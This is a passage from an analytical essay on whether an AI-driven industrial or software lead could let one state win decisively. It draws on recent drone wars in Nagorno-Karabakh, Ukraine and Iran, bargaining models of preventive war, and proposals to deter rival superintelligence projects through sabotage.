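A leader would pull further and further ahead if growth itself kept speeding up. Economists call this superexponential growth. More output buys more AI and robot labour, which produces still more output, so a bigger economy can grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility using the formula

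*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. Suppose country A starts at 60 and B at 40, with *k* equal to 1/600 per year. A initially grows at 10 percent a year and B at 6.7 percent. After five years A has 120 and B has 60, so the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 2. After nine years A has 600 and B has 100, a ratio of 6. In year ten the formula gives A infinite output, which shows that no real economy could follow it for long.

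The formula also leaves out trade between countries, so it doesn't account for the size of trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded with one another, they would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world in this way. A country might be able to reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

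Leaving the world market would be painful, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to recreate the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Forethought considers a case in which a break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half the world's output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy were doubling in months, it could recover quickly. Threatening to leave might also win it better terms without a break. But this comparison uses only total output. A country that kept 60 percent of world output might still be in a much weaker position if it lost its supply of advanced chips.

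A lead can also disappear because growth has limits. Suppose two states have equal territory, and each has enough energy and materials to grow to 4,096 times its starting size. Output doubles every month, and the leader is six months ahead. It reaches the limit in month 12, with 64 times its rival's output. The leader then stops growing while the rival keeps doubling, and by month 18 the two are equal.

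The leader can make a temporary advantage permanent by using it to take resources that its rival will need. Shulman points out that most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls on oceans and Antarctica, and that no state owns the Moon or the asteroids. A state whose stock of machines doubled 12 times in a year could occupy these places before anyone else arrived. The latecomer might then match the leader's technology but have permanently fewer resources. This is the best argument that a lead could become permanent, because it holds even if every secret leaks. It requires space industry to expand very quickly, and other states to let one country claim what the Outer Space Treaty, in Shulman's paraphrase, calls the common heritage of all mankind.

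Forethought is unsure whether there would be a winner-take-all race for these resources. A country with 60 percent of world output might get 90 percent of the solar system's resources, or it might get 60 percent. In the second case, expanding into space would preserve, but could not create, the country's dominance on Earth.

### Copying the software

A software lead can take effect faster than an industrial one because a better control program can go to every compatible machine in the fleet at once, whereas each new drone has to be built. Under the square law, a program that made each machine four times as effective would be worth as much as doubling the number of machines, which would take a year of manufacturing if production doubled yearly.

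A software lead might also compound. Shulman describes AI systems doing the research that improves the next systems, so that the doubling time of software capabilities falls from a year to six months, then three months, then one. A small difference in AI between two alliances could then become a large one before either had built many more weapons.

A rival that stole the program could install it across its own fleet just as quickly. Forethought considers copying in general the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions made elsewhere, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved its answers by spending longer on them, similar systems became much easier to build, even though the company kept the model private. The Chinese company DeepSeek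 copied and improved on American training techniques to make its R1 model. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any system they can pay to use.

Much of the technology might reach rivals through ordinary sales. Forethought expects American AI to be most profitable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American system might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. Washington could ban such sales, but a ban would reduce American companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

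The software leader therefore might not become the industrial leader. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. In their first phase of industrial growth, people work under AI direction, before autonomous machines take over. A country with many factories and workers would start that phase with an advantage if it could obtain good enough AI.

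A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and human spying will fall sharply once AI systems replace the staff who know how the technology works. He thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, if other countries neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. His claim about secrecy is more convincing for a research model inside a guarded data centre than for the program in an attack drone, because thousands of copies of that program would cross enemy territory and some would come down intact. Designers could encrypt the program or have the drone erase it, but the enemy would still learn something from watching the drones fight.

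Open models, which developers publish for anyone to download, give a trailing state another way to catch up. The lag between the best open and closed models is a useful measure of how quickly general AI skills spread, but it doesn't measure a gap in weapons. It is estimated from public tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, and secret military systems aren't included. A state that was months behind on those tests could be years behind in making jam-resistant radios, or level with the leader in recognising tanks from the air.

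### Getting armed forces to use it

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that success in commercial AI will carry over to war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* he argues that commercial systems work because orderly societies give them plentiful data, stable rules and fairly clear goals, and that war damages all three. In his account, machine learning automates prediction, filling in missing information from past examples, but people still have to collect the right data and decide what is worth doing.

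Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to automation. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of past examples, clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change rapidly. War seems to come close to meeting only one of the eight, tolerance for error, and nuclear operations and hostage rescues don't meet even that one. If AI speeds up war, the fighting will also change faster, so examples from last month's battles will be less useful.

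The computer scientist David Parnas raised an early version of this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan for automated missile defence. Parnas argued that engineers could not know in advance what enemy missiles and decoys would look like, and could not test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had corrected military software in the field during the Vietnam War, but they would not have time to do that in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. A new control program for drones would also get its first realistic test in battle.

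Some of Lindsay's argument is out of date. He describes general AI as science fiction and says command decisions need background knowledge and common sense that machines lack. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems, although he still considered them far from AGI. Systems that reason more generally should cope better with situations missing from their training data. They would still lack information about weapons an enemy had kept hidden, and somebody would still have to decide the war's aims.

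Organisational problems can slow the leader and the follower alike. An army may take years to adopt a program that its own country's companies invented, which is why Scharre expects large-scale machine warfare to take decades to arrive. An enemy that steals the program may be no better at using it, since a spy can quickly copy a program but not the organisation that knows how to use it. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a chapter by RAND researchers, counts effective governance and access to talent, data and computing power among the things that determine military competitiveness in AI. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe AI technologies as "diffusing widely" into new military and intelligence applications, but an army can find more uses for AI without reorganising around it.

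### Mass, hiding, command and cyber defence

How useful a lead would be also depends on the kind of fighting that AI favours. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) break the problem into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the US military should look for ways to use AI that rely on mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience.

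Fighting with large numbers of weapons would usually favor the side with the bigger automated industry. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a scenario from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a better-equipped force. The calculation uses a model from the First World War era, presumably Lanchester's square law, and the cheap drones might not win under his linear law.

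Cheap weapons can also help a state with a smaller army. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop et al., 2026) suggests that large numbers of expendable drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces. Other countries facing a stronger enemy can benefit in the same way. If a drone costs far less than the vehicle or aircraft it destroys, the weaker side can afford losses that would ruin it in a contest of expensive weapons. This advantage shrinks if the stronger side also switches to cheap drones, because it can build more of them.

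The other three recommendations could help a trailing state survive. Deception, through decoys and false signals, would make the leading state waste weapons and leave it uncertain what it had destroyed. Under mission command, a commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to achieve it, so a force can keep fighting after losing its headquarters or communications. Cyber resilience would make it harder to disable the whole force by attacking its software. The leading state could also use all three, but they matter more to a side that mainly needs to survive.

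### When a lead would last

Copying limits how long a head start can be. If a rival can reproduce the first self-building factory within a year, the leader is never more than a year ahead. If industrial capacity doubles every year, that lead gives the leader at most twice the rival's capacity. A war at that ratio would bring heavy losses, and better tactics or defensible ground could still change the result. If capacity doubles every month, the same lead gives a ratio of 4,096 to 1. Whether a year's delay in copying would be fatal therefore depends on the doubling time of an economy run by machines, which nobody has observed.

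A lead is most likely to last if the leader's industry doubles in weeks or months, and doubles several times before rivals can copy it. The leader would also need armed forces that can use the new machines, a supply of chips and materials that others cannot cut off, and enough transport to get the machines to the fighting in large numbers. Even then, it would have to take control of scarce resources before its rivals caught up, or keep growing faster than they did.

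If growth is closer to Binder's yearly doubling, the lead looks much more fragile. Rivals would have time to buy or steal the technology, combine their economies and build defences. A leader that sold its AI abroad would help them do so. States could also agree on limits in advance. Shulman thinks each major power would dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the others, which makes a deal possible. He expects a deal to be much harder to reach once a scramble for power has begun. Without one, a leader that expected to lose its advantage would have a reason to use it early.

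## What wars fought with drones and AI have shown

The closest evidence on these predictions comes from three recent conflicts: Azerbaijan's recapture of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and 2023, Russia's war in Ukraine, and the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran in 2026. None was fully automated. People flew most of the drones, commanded the strikes and held nearly all the captured ground. But machines did a lot of work that soldiers and pilots used to do, so these wars partly test whether such machines allow the side with a lead to win a total victory.

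### Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region inside Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. Ethnic Armenians, backed by Armenia, had controlled it and several surrounding districts since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked in September 2020 and won in 44 days.

Azerbaijan's drones automated only a few tasks. Crews on the ground flew the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, which carried a camera and small guided bombs. The Israeli-made Harop, a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it, could home in on radar signals without a pilot. Azerbaijan also converted old biplanes to fly unmanned as bait, and Armenian air defences gave away their positions by firing at them. People did the rest of the fighting, including the capture of the hilltop town of Shusha, which Azerbaijani infantry took at close quarters after climbing wooded slopes. Armenia accepted a ceasefire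 soon afterwards.

Analysts disagree about how much the drones contributed. Researchers working from photographs and videos counted more than 200 Armenian tanks destroyed or captured, many of them by drones. But drones film their own hits and artillery does not, so a count based on footage probably overstates the drones' share.

Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021), in *Stabilità politica e instabilità militare*, compared Karabakh with the civil wars in Libya and Syria. They concluded that drones had neither tilted the balance towards attackers, nor narrowed the gap between strong and weak, nor made close combat obsolete. The assault on Shusha supports the conclusion about close combat. The conclusion about attackers is harder to reconcile with Karabakh, since the attacker won. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara and colleagues, 2022) argues that drones are vulnerable to attack,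 need costly equipment and trained operators, and achieve little against an enemy who hides well. Armenia's ageing air defences, however, struggled to detect small drones, and many of its vehicles sat in the open. Biddle explains the 1991 Gulf War in a similar way.

Azerbaijan also had about three times Armenia's population and an economy more than three times as large. Its victory is therefore weak evidence about what a small lead can achieve, however much drones contributed.

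Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 was also incomplete. It regained the surrounding districts and part of Karabakh itself, but Armenians kept control of the rest, and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were deployed. From December 2022, Azerbaijan blocked the only road between the enclave and Armenia, which caused severe shortages of food and medicine. On 19 September 2023 it attacked again, and within about a day the enclave's leaders agreed to disarm. More than 100,000 people, almost the entire Armenian population, fled to Armenia, most of them within a week. The enclave's government dissolved itself at the start of 2024.

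This is the closest any of the three wars has come to the outcome expected under the winner-take-all argument. Azerbaijan used drones, but a nine-month blockade had already weakened the defenders, Armenia did not send its army, and the Russian peacekeepers did not stop the attack. Azerbaijan promised the Armenians equal rights if they stayed. Few believed the promise, and they had no way to enforce it once their forces had disarmed. Because the road to Armenia was open again, they could flee rather than submit or die. A population on an island or surrounded by hostile states might not have that choice.

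### Ukraine's static front

Ukraine had no real drone industry when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky says the country will build 10 million drones in 2026, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), and Russia is likely to build more than 7 million. Neither side has yet won a decisive victory, which suggests that mass production of cheap machines does not by itself make wars decisive.

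The number of drone hits has grown. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) gives monthly figures from the Ukrainian defence ministry, which counted about 106,000 Russian targets hit by Ukrainian drones in January 2026 and about 257,000 in October. The ministry also says that drones killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers between January and mid-November. It checks the hits against recorded data, but the ministry is counting its own side's successes in wartime.

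The front hardly moved while the monthly count more than doubled. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) compared maps from May and November and found little change, although Ukraine gained the upper hand in several places. Ukraine's largest reported success was an operation around Oleksandrivka that retook 875 square kilometres in ten months (the Estonian broadcaster ERR, *Ukraina, USA, EL ja NATO teatasid valmisolekust alustada Venemaaga rahuläbirääkimisi*). At that rate, Ukraine would need more than a century to retake the roughly 120,000 square kilometres that Russia holds, about a fifth of the country.

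Long-range drones have not settled the war either. Ukraine says it destroyed 4,859 of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones in October, or more than 150 a day (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says*, 2026). Russia has kept attacking Ukraine's ports, factories and power supply, and Ukraine has struck deep into Russia, but neither government has given in.

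The two sides' political positions, like the front, have moved little. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a large prisoner exchange but no agreement on territory. Russia still demands that Ukraine leave the parts of the eastern Donbas region that Russian troops have failed to capture. At the end of November Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the current line, which he called a "very big compromise" (*Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*, The Kyiv Independent). On 4 December Ukraine, its European backers and the United States announced that they had agreed a common position and invited Russia to name a date for talks.

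Russia demanded Donbas despite heavy losses. ERR cites a Bloomberg report, based on a Western government's estimate, that almost 70,000 Russian soldiers were killed or badly wounded in November, the most in any month since the invasion. In the bargaining model, losses like these should make both sides more willing to settle. The two sides have not yet settled, perhaps because each government expects the next few months of fighting to improve its terms, or because neither trusts the other to keep a deal.

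### Why constant surveillance may favour the defender

A belt of land on either side of the front has become deadly for anyone who moves. NPR puts its width at roughly 16 to 32 kilometres on each side. Some Ukrainian officials say it reaches 50 kilometres in places, according to *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi* in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list. Drones watch this "kill zone" day and night, and thermal cameras detect body heat in the dark. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that a group of soldiers took four hours to walk one kilometre because they had to hide each time they heard a drone.

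Both armies are under the same surveillance, but it hurts an attacker more, because a defender can stay under cover while an attacker has to cross open ground, where the risk adds up with every kilometre. As an invented example, suppose a soldier has a 10 percent chance of being hit in each kilometre. About 35 percent would get across a zone 10 kilometres deep, so the attacker would have to send about 290 soldiers to get 100 to the far side. Only 12 percent would get across a zone 20 kilometres deep, so the attacker would have to send about 820. A deeper zone can therefore stop an offensive even if individual soldiers still get through.

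An attacker would normally mass troops and vehicles at one point and break through before the defender could respond. Drones make that very difficult. Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* reports that about 3,000 Ukrainian troops fly reconnaissance drones around the clock and that a brigade's command centre receives up to 60 video feeds, so Ukraine spots any Russian attempt to mass forces within minutes. According to Večernji list, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that neither side could gather enough infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front to break through.

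Russia instead sends groups of two to eight soldiers creeping forward through woods and ruins. Assembling one such group at the front can take two or three days, a Ukrainian military spokesman said in another Večernji list article, *Smrtonosna zona duga oko 20 km gdje se vode najžešće bitke*. This matters for the winner-take-all premise because small groups arriving days apart lose the benefit of superior numbers, as in the earlier example of landings across a strait.

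Drone pilots scattered over many kilometres can still concentrate their attacks on one vehicle, then turn to another. A defender can therefore hold a long front with very few people. Rob Lee, an analyst, told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile in many places. These soldiers mostly stay hidden and report Russian movements to drone crews farther back.

But defenders also have to move. They need food, ammunition and replacements, and their wounded sometimes have to walk or crawl several kilometres before a vehicle can reach them. Bad weather weakens the defence further. Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 688 Russian troops on 12 November 2026, but only 437 the next day, when Russia attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*). A year earlier, Russian troops had used fog and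 rain to break into Pokrovsk after about a year of failed attempts.

A defender that loses its drones is in much worse trouble than one hampered by fog. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* calls a unit that cannot keep surveillance drones overhead "exceedingly vulnerable". Ukraine has tried to put Russia in that position. In early 2026 its heavy bomber drones attacked Russian jammers and air defences first, so that other drones could fly deeper. *Фронтовата линия се променя* (2026), from the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, cites experts who say the range of Ukrainian strikes grew from about 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front in a few weeks. The campaign made Russian supply and movement harder but did not bring a breakthrough.

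The stalemate in Ukraine may exist only because each side can see the other's forces, so it doesn't rule out a sudden collapse in a future war. If one side could destroy the other's surveillance and keep its own, it could mass its forces again while its enemy could not. A small lead in drone warfare might then have very large effects on the ground. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has gained such an advantage in surveillance across the whole front, so this possibility remains untested.

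Justin Bronk, an air power specialist writing in Foreign Affairs, gives another reason to be careful with the example. Neither side controls the air, and both lost so many of their best armoured units early on that neither has managed large-scale manoeuvre since mid-2023. He argues that these conditions favour small drones. An air force able to bomb drone crews, factories and command posts freely might face a much weaker defence.

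### Robots without infantry, drones without pilots

In April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time in the war, taken an enemy position using only ground robots and drones. He said that no Ukrainian infantry took part and that the Russian occupants surrendered. He did not disclose the position's location or size, according to eWeek's *Ukraine Captures Russian Position Using Only Robots in Historic First*. Experts who spoke to The Moscow Times for *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the announcement mainly a public relations move, though in the newspaper's view it reflected real growth in unmanned warfare.

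In an earlier, better documented operation in December 2024, a Ukrainian National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv without exposing any soldiers in the initial assault. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026) describes ground vehicles laying and clearing mines and firing on the defenders, with drones overhead for surveillance and bombing. Human pilots in separate places controlled all the machines, watching shared video and timing their moves by hand. The machines did not communicate with each other. Once the Russian defences were destroyed, infantry moved in, and Ukrainian soldiers still held the ground more than a year later.

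Ground robots have become common since then. Ukraine recorded over 30,000 ground robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The count includes missions to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Robots that deliver ammunition make a defence easier to sustain, so this growth could as easily strengthen the stalemate as break it.

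Software has taken over some tasks from pilots, mostly because of jamming. When Russian or Ukrainian jammers cut the radio link, a growing number of drones continue under onboard software until the operator regains control or the mission ends. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and choose targets by itself, using a commercially available Nvidia processor, and could navigate by comparing its camera view with stored images of the ground. Investigators can identify a drone's components from its wreckage, but not how often its software picks the right target.

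In 2020, a Turkish-made drone struck retreating fighters in Libya. Mark Milley, formerly the top American general, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, call this "perhaps the first drone attack conducted without human input". Their caution is sensible, because outside observers can rarely tell whether an operator approved an attack.

Petraeus and Flanagan so far count only thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting among millions of remotely controlled machines, which is probably well below 1 percent. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence about the mass use of remotely controlled machines, but only very weak evidence about armies of machines that fight by themselves.

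### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during negotiations over its nuclear programme. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other officials. President Donald Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to take control of their government.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American company Palantir, sped up targeting in Iran. Maven combines intelligence from many sensors and helps staff find targets and assign weapons to them. Crews still flew the aircraft, and officers commanded the strikes. The Carnegie Endowment is much less sure that the US military can soon put AI into physical machines that act autonomously.

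*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If so, an air campaign flown entirely by human pilots could be partly autonomous. It is hard to tell from public information how far this was true in Iran, or how many strikes would have happened without Maven.

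American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, or more than 330 a day, as Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Iran fired back throughout, launching over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. It destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf.

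Scharre takes this as a sign that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between the United States and weaker opponents. The claim needs some qualification, since Iran lost far more than it destroyed. But Iran could make the Gulf dangerous for shipping without winning an exchange of fire, as long as it kept enough missiles, drones and mines.

The fighting stopped on 8 April without a settlement. Talks failed, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, under which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and could sell its oil freely. That ceasefire collapsed in July. By August, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026), Washington appeared ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait, hoping that Tehran would eventually give way on its nuclear programme.

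Iran had not given way by early December. The United States wants it to end its nuclear programme and to dilute or hand over several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which is probably still hidden in the country. Iran refuses to discuss either demand until Washington meets Iran's conditions. Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours* lists seven, including an end to the blockade and sanctions, the withdrawal of American forces from the region and compensation for war damage. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and was not seeking regime change. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated that the strait would stay closed until all of Iran's conditions were met, according to *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from the Russian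 state outlet Sputnik.

Oil still moves through the strait, so "closed" is an exaggeration. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, roughly 80 percent of the pre-war level, and that about two-thirds of this went through the strait in convoys under American protection. Iran is also suffering badly, with consumer prices in October 88.7 percent higher than a year before and a currency that has kept falling. Iran can make the strait dangerous but cannot fully shut it. The United States has so far been unable to make Iran comply, even though it can ruin Iran's economy.

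Rapid destruction has therefore not brought political submission. The bargaining model helps to explain why, since Iran can demand concessions up to the point where the United States would rather keep fighting. The Iranian parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, described much the same strategy when he promised to raise "the cost of the enemy's decision so high" that the blockade stopped being worthwhile. The war also did political damage in Washington. Republicans lost control of Congress in November, and Vice President JD Vance named the war as one reason, according to the Slovenian outlet 24ur in *Trump umirja retoriko do Irana, a dogovor ostaja negotov*.

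The two sides also face a commitment problem. 24ur reports that Iran's leaders remember that the bombing began during negotiations. They fear that the United States and Israel could attack again if Iran gave up its means of pressure. They therefore have little trust in an American promise not to attack, and more strikes won't make that promise more believable. The United States has a similar reason to doubt an Iranian promise to limit its nuclear programme after the blockade ends.

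None of this shows that Iran could withstand conquest, because the United States bombed and blockaded the country but did not occupy it. Iran's government kept its police, its officials and its ability to refuse American demands. A fully automated force that could land in large numbers, patrol cities and seize the uranium would not need Iran's agreement to do so. But the United States was far stronger than Iran by almost any measure and still could not disable it without sacrifices that American voters would reject, so it did not have a decisive advantage as defined here.

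### Would autonomy change the result?

Sceptics such as Biddle and Calcara's team think drones have changed the details of war more than its logic. They argue that armies respond to each new way of finding targets by hiding, dispersing or shooting back, and that the side that adapts better does better. Biddle applied this argument to Ukraine in 2023, pointing out that some offensives succeeded and others failed with much the same technology. Amos Fox argues that drones cannot take or hold ground, close borders or protect people. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites him in arguing that observers have exaggerated what drones can do.

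The later fighting supports parts of this. Drones in Ukraine have made attacking harder, and infantry still hold the trenches, though in very small numbers. But one of the sceptics' conclusions now looks weaker. Calcara and his co-authors found in 2021 that drones had not narrowed the gap between strong and weak states. Ukraine has since used them to hold off a much larger army, and Iran has used them alongside missiles and mines to resist the United States. The wars they studied, in Libya, Syria and Karabakh, involved far fewer drones than the millions that Russia and Ukraine now build each year.

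Petraeus, a retired general who led American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and his co-author Flanagan expect autonomy to make a much bigger difference than remotely piloted drones have. They argue that an army that controls its drones by radio can lose them to jamming at any moment, so it has a strong reason to let the drones complete their missions on their own. They expect the next machines to operate independently from launch, within limits a commander sets beforehand. Finally, these machines would join into formations the size of a platoon or battalion, sharing information and coordinating without waiting for people. Such a formation could exploit an opening that lasts only a few seconds, and an enemy whose officers approve each strike would always respond too late.

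Petraeus and Flanagan expect the winner to be the side that works out how to turn a commander's intentions into instructions machines can follow, and then rebuilds its units and training around that, not the side with the most drones. This advantage is different from having a larger factory or a better chip, and the United States doesn't have it yet. Its Replicator programme was meant to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered hundreds. They also report that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine.

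Petraeus and Flanagan don't establish that faster machines would make offensives succeed. They write that autonomous formations will keep an attack going when jamming cuts communications, but jamming isn't the main reason attacks fail in Ukraine. Both armies already have drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect, and the front has stayed where it is. Attacks fail largely because the defender sees them coming, and a defender with autonomous drones would respond faster too. The advantage Petraeus and Flanagan describe is clearest against an enemy that still relies on remote control, and it is much less obvious who benefits once both sides have autonomous formations.

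Fibre-optic drones are an incomplete test, though, because each still needs a pilot and reacts at human speed. Autonomy would remove the limit on how many machines a force can use at once, and could make heavy losses bearable. In the earlier calculation, only 12 percent of attackers crossed a kill zone 20 kilometres deep. That would be a catastrophe for an army of people, but a state that could replace its robots cheaply might send 10,000 and accept losing 8,800 to get 1,200 across. Whether those robots could hold the ground would depend on how many machines the defender had left and how quickly each side could bring up more.

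Petraeus and Flanagan expect that techniques may soon become obsolete within days. If so, a lead in autonomous tactics might last only that long, and an attacker would have to win before the enemy adapted. Russia and Ukraine have had years to learn from each other's machines. A war could go very differently if it began with one side's autonomous formations ready and the other's still being planned, but no war so far has started that way.

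## Preventive attack and nuclear weapons

A state that expects to fall behind in a winner-take-all contest has a reason to attack before that happens. Political scientists call this preventive war. Two governments might fight such a war because both believe a small lead in machines will be decisive, even if they are wrong.

### Cheap wars and shrinking leads

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. If A fights today, it wins 70 on average. B is catching up, so A expects a settlement worth only 60 if it waits. If A loses 15 from the fighting itself, war is worth 55 and A does better to wait. If machines cut those losses to 2, war is worth 68 and A does better to attack. A does better to attack whenever its losses from fighting are below 10, the amount it would lose by waiting.

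A's chance of winning is the same in both cases. Automation could therefore cause a preventive war by making war cheaper, even if it doesn't make battles more decisive.

If B also loses 2 by fighting, it would end up with 28, so it would rather avoid war by giving A 68 and keeping 32. But that offer runs into the commitment problem, because B will later be strong enough to insist on keeping 40, which would leave A with less than 68. Only something that B hands over now and cannot take back, such as a strip of territory, would make up the difference.

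Powell (2006) worked out when no such deal is possible. Let *W*<sub>A</sub> and *W*<sub>B</sub> be what each side would get from a war today, and let *F* be what B will be able to insist on in future. A cannot count on more than 100 − *F*, so it attacks if *W*<sub>A</sub> is greater than that. Leaving aside any discount for future gains, this rearranges to

*F* − *W*<sub>B</sub> > 100 − (*W*<sub>A</sub> + *W*<sub>B</sub>)

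The left side is what B gains by waiting, and the right side is what a war today would destroy. In the less destructive war, B gains 12 by waiting and fighting would destroy 4, so A attacks. When each side would lose 15 in a war, B gains 25 by waiting but fighting would destroy 30, which leaves room for a deal.

A winner-take-all contest makes the problem much worse. Suppose a small lead makes A certain to win today, but next year a small lead will make B certain to win. If what they are fighting over is worth 100, B gains 100 by waiting. Peace can hold only if the two sides' combined losses from a war would be at least 100.

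### Reasons to wait anyway

Sudden shifts in the balance of power are more dangerous than gradual ones. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites a later argument by Fearon that rational states may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change. If A's decline took ten years, A would lose about one point by putting off a war for a year, and B could make that up with a small concession each year. Goldstein's historical examples of sudden changes include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked, and Iraq's nuclear programme, which Israel bombed in 1981. An automated economy that doubled every month would shift the balance far more suddenly than one that doubled every year.

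The example also assumes that one war would permanently prevent A's decline. Iraq responded to the Israeli bombing with a larger, secret weapons programme. If B can rebuild after an attack, A has to fight another war or accept the decline it was trying to avoid.

A state that is behind may not want to attack, as the political scientist Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the research and use it more effectively. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy what China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system built by a private company.

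Uncertainty about who is ahead can make a government more or less likely to attack. Suppose A thinks fighting today is equally likely to win it 50 or 70 on average. Even a war with small losses is then worth only 58, so A does better to wait for 60. But if A also sees a one-in-five chance of getting nothing later, waiting is worth only 48, and attacking is better again. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also concludes that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong or might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

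Two other contributors to the 2025 volume disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when nobody knows how close anyone is to it, so getting through that period quickly might help. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state would feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

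### Sabotage instead of war

A state might stop a rival's rise without a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner dominance through superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. An attacker could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed.

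*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making this standoff more predictable. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to verify what the computers in them are used for. The clearest trigger for an attack would be an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI systems carrying out AI research with no people involved.

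*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such sabotage is feasible. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Iran has already bombed data centres in wartime, hitting Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

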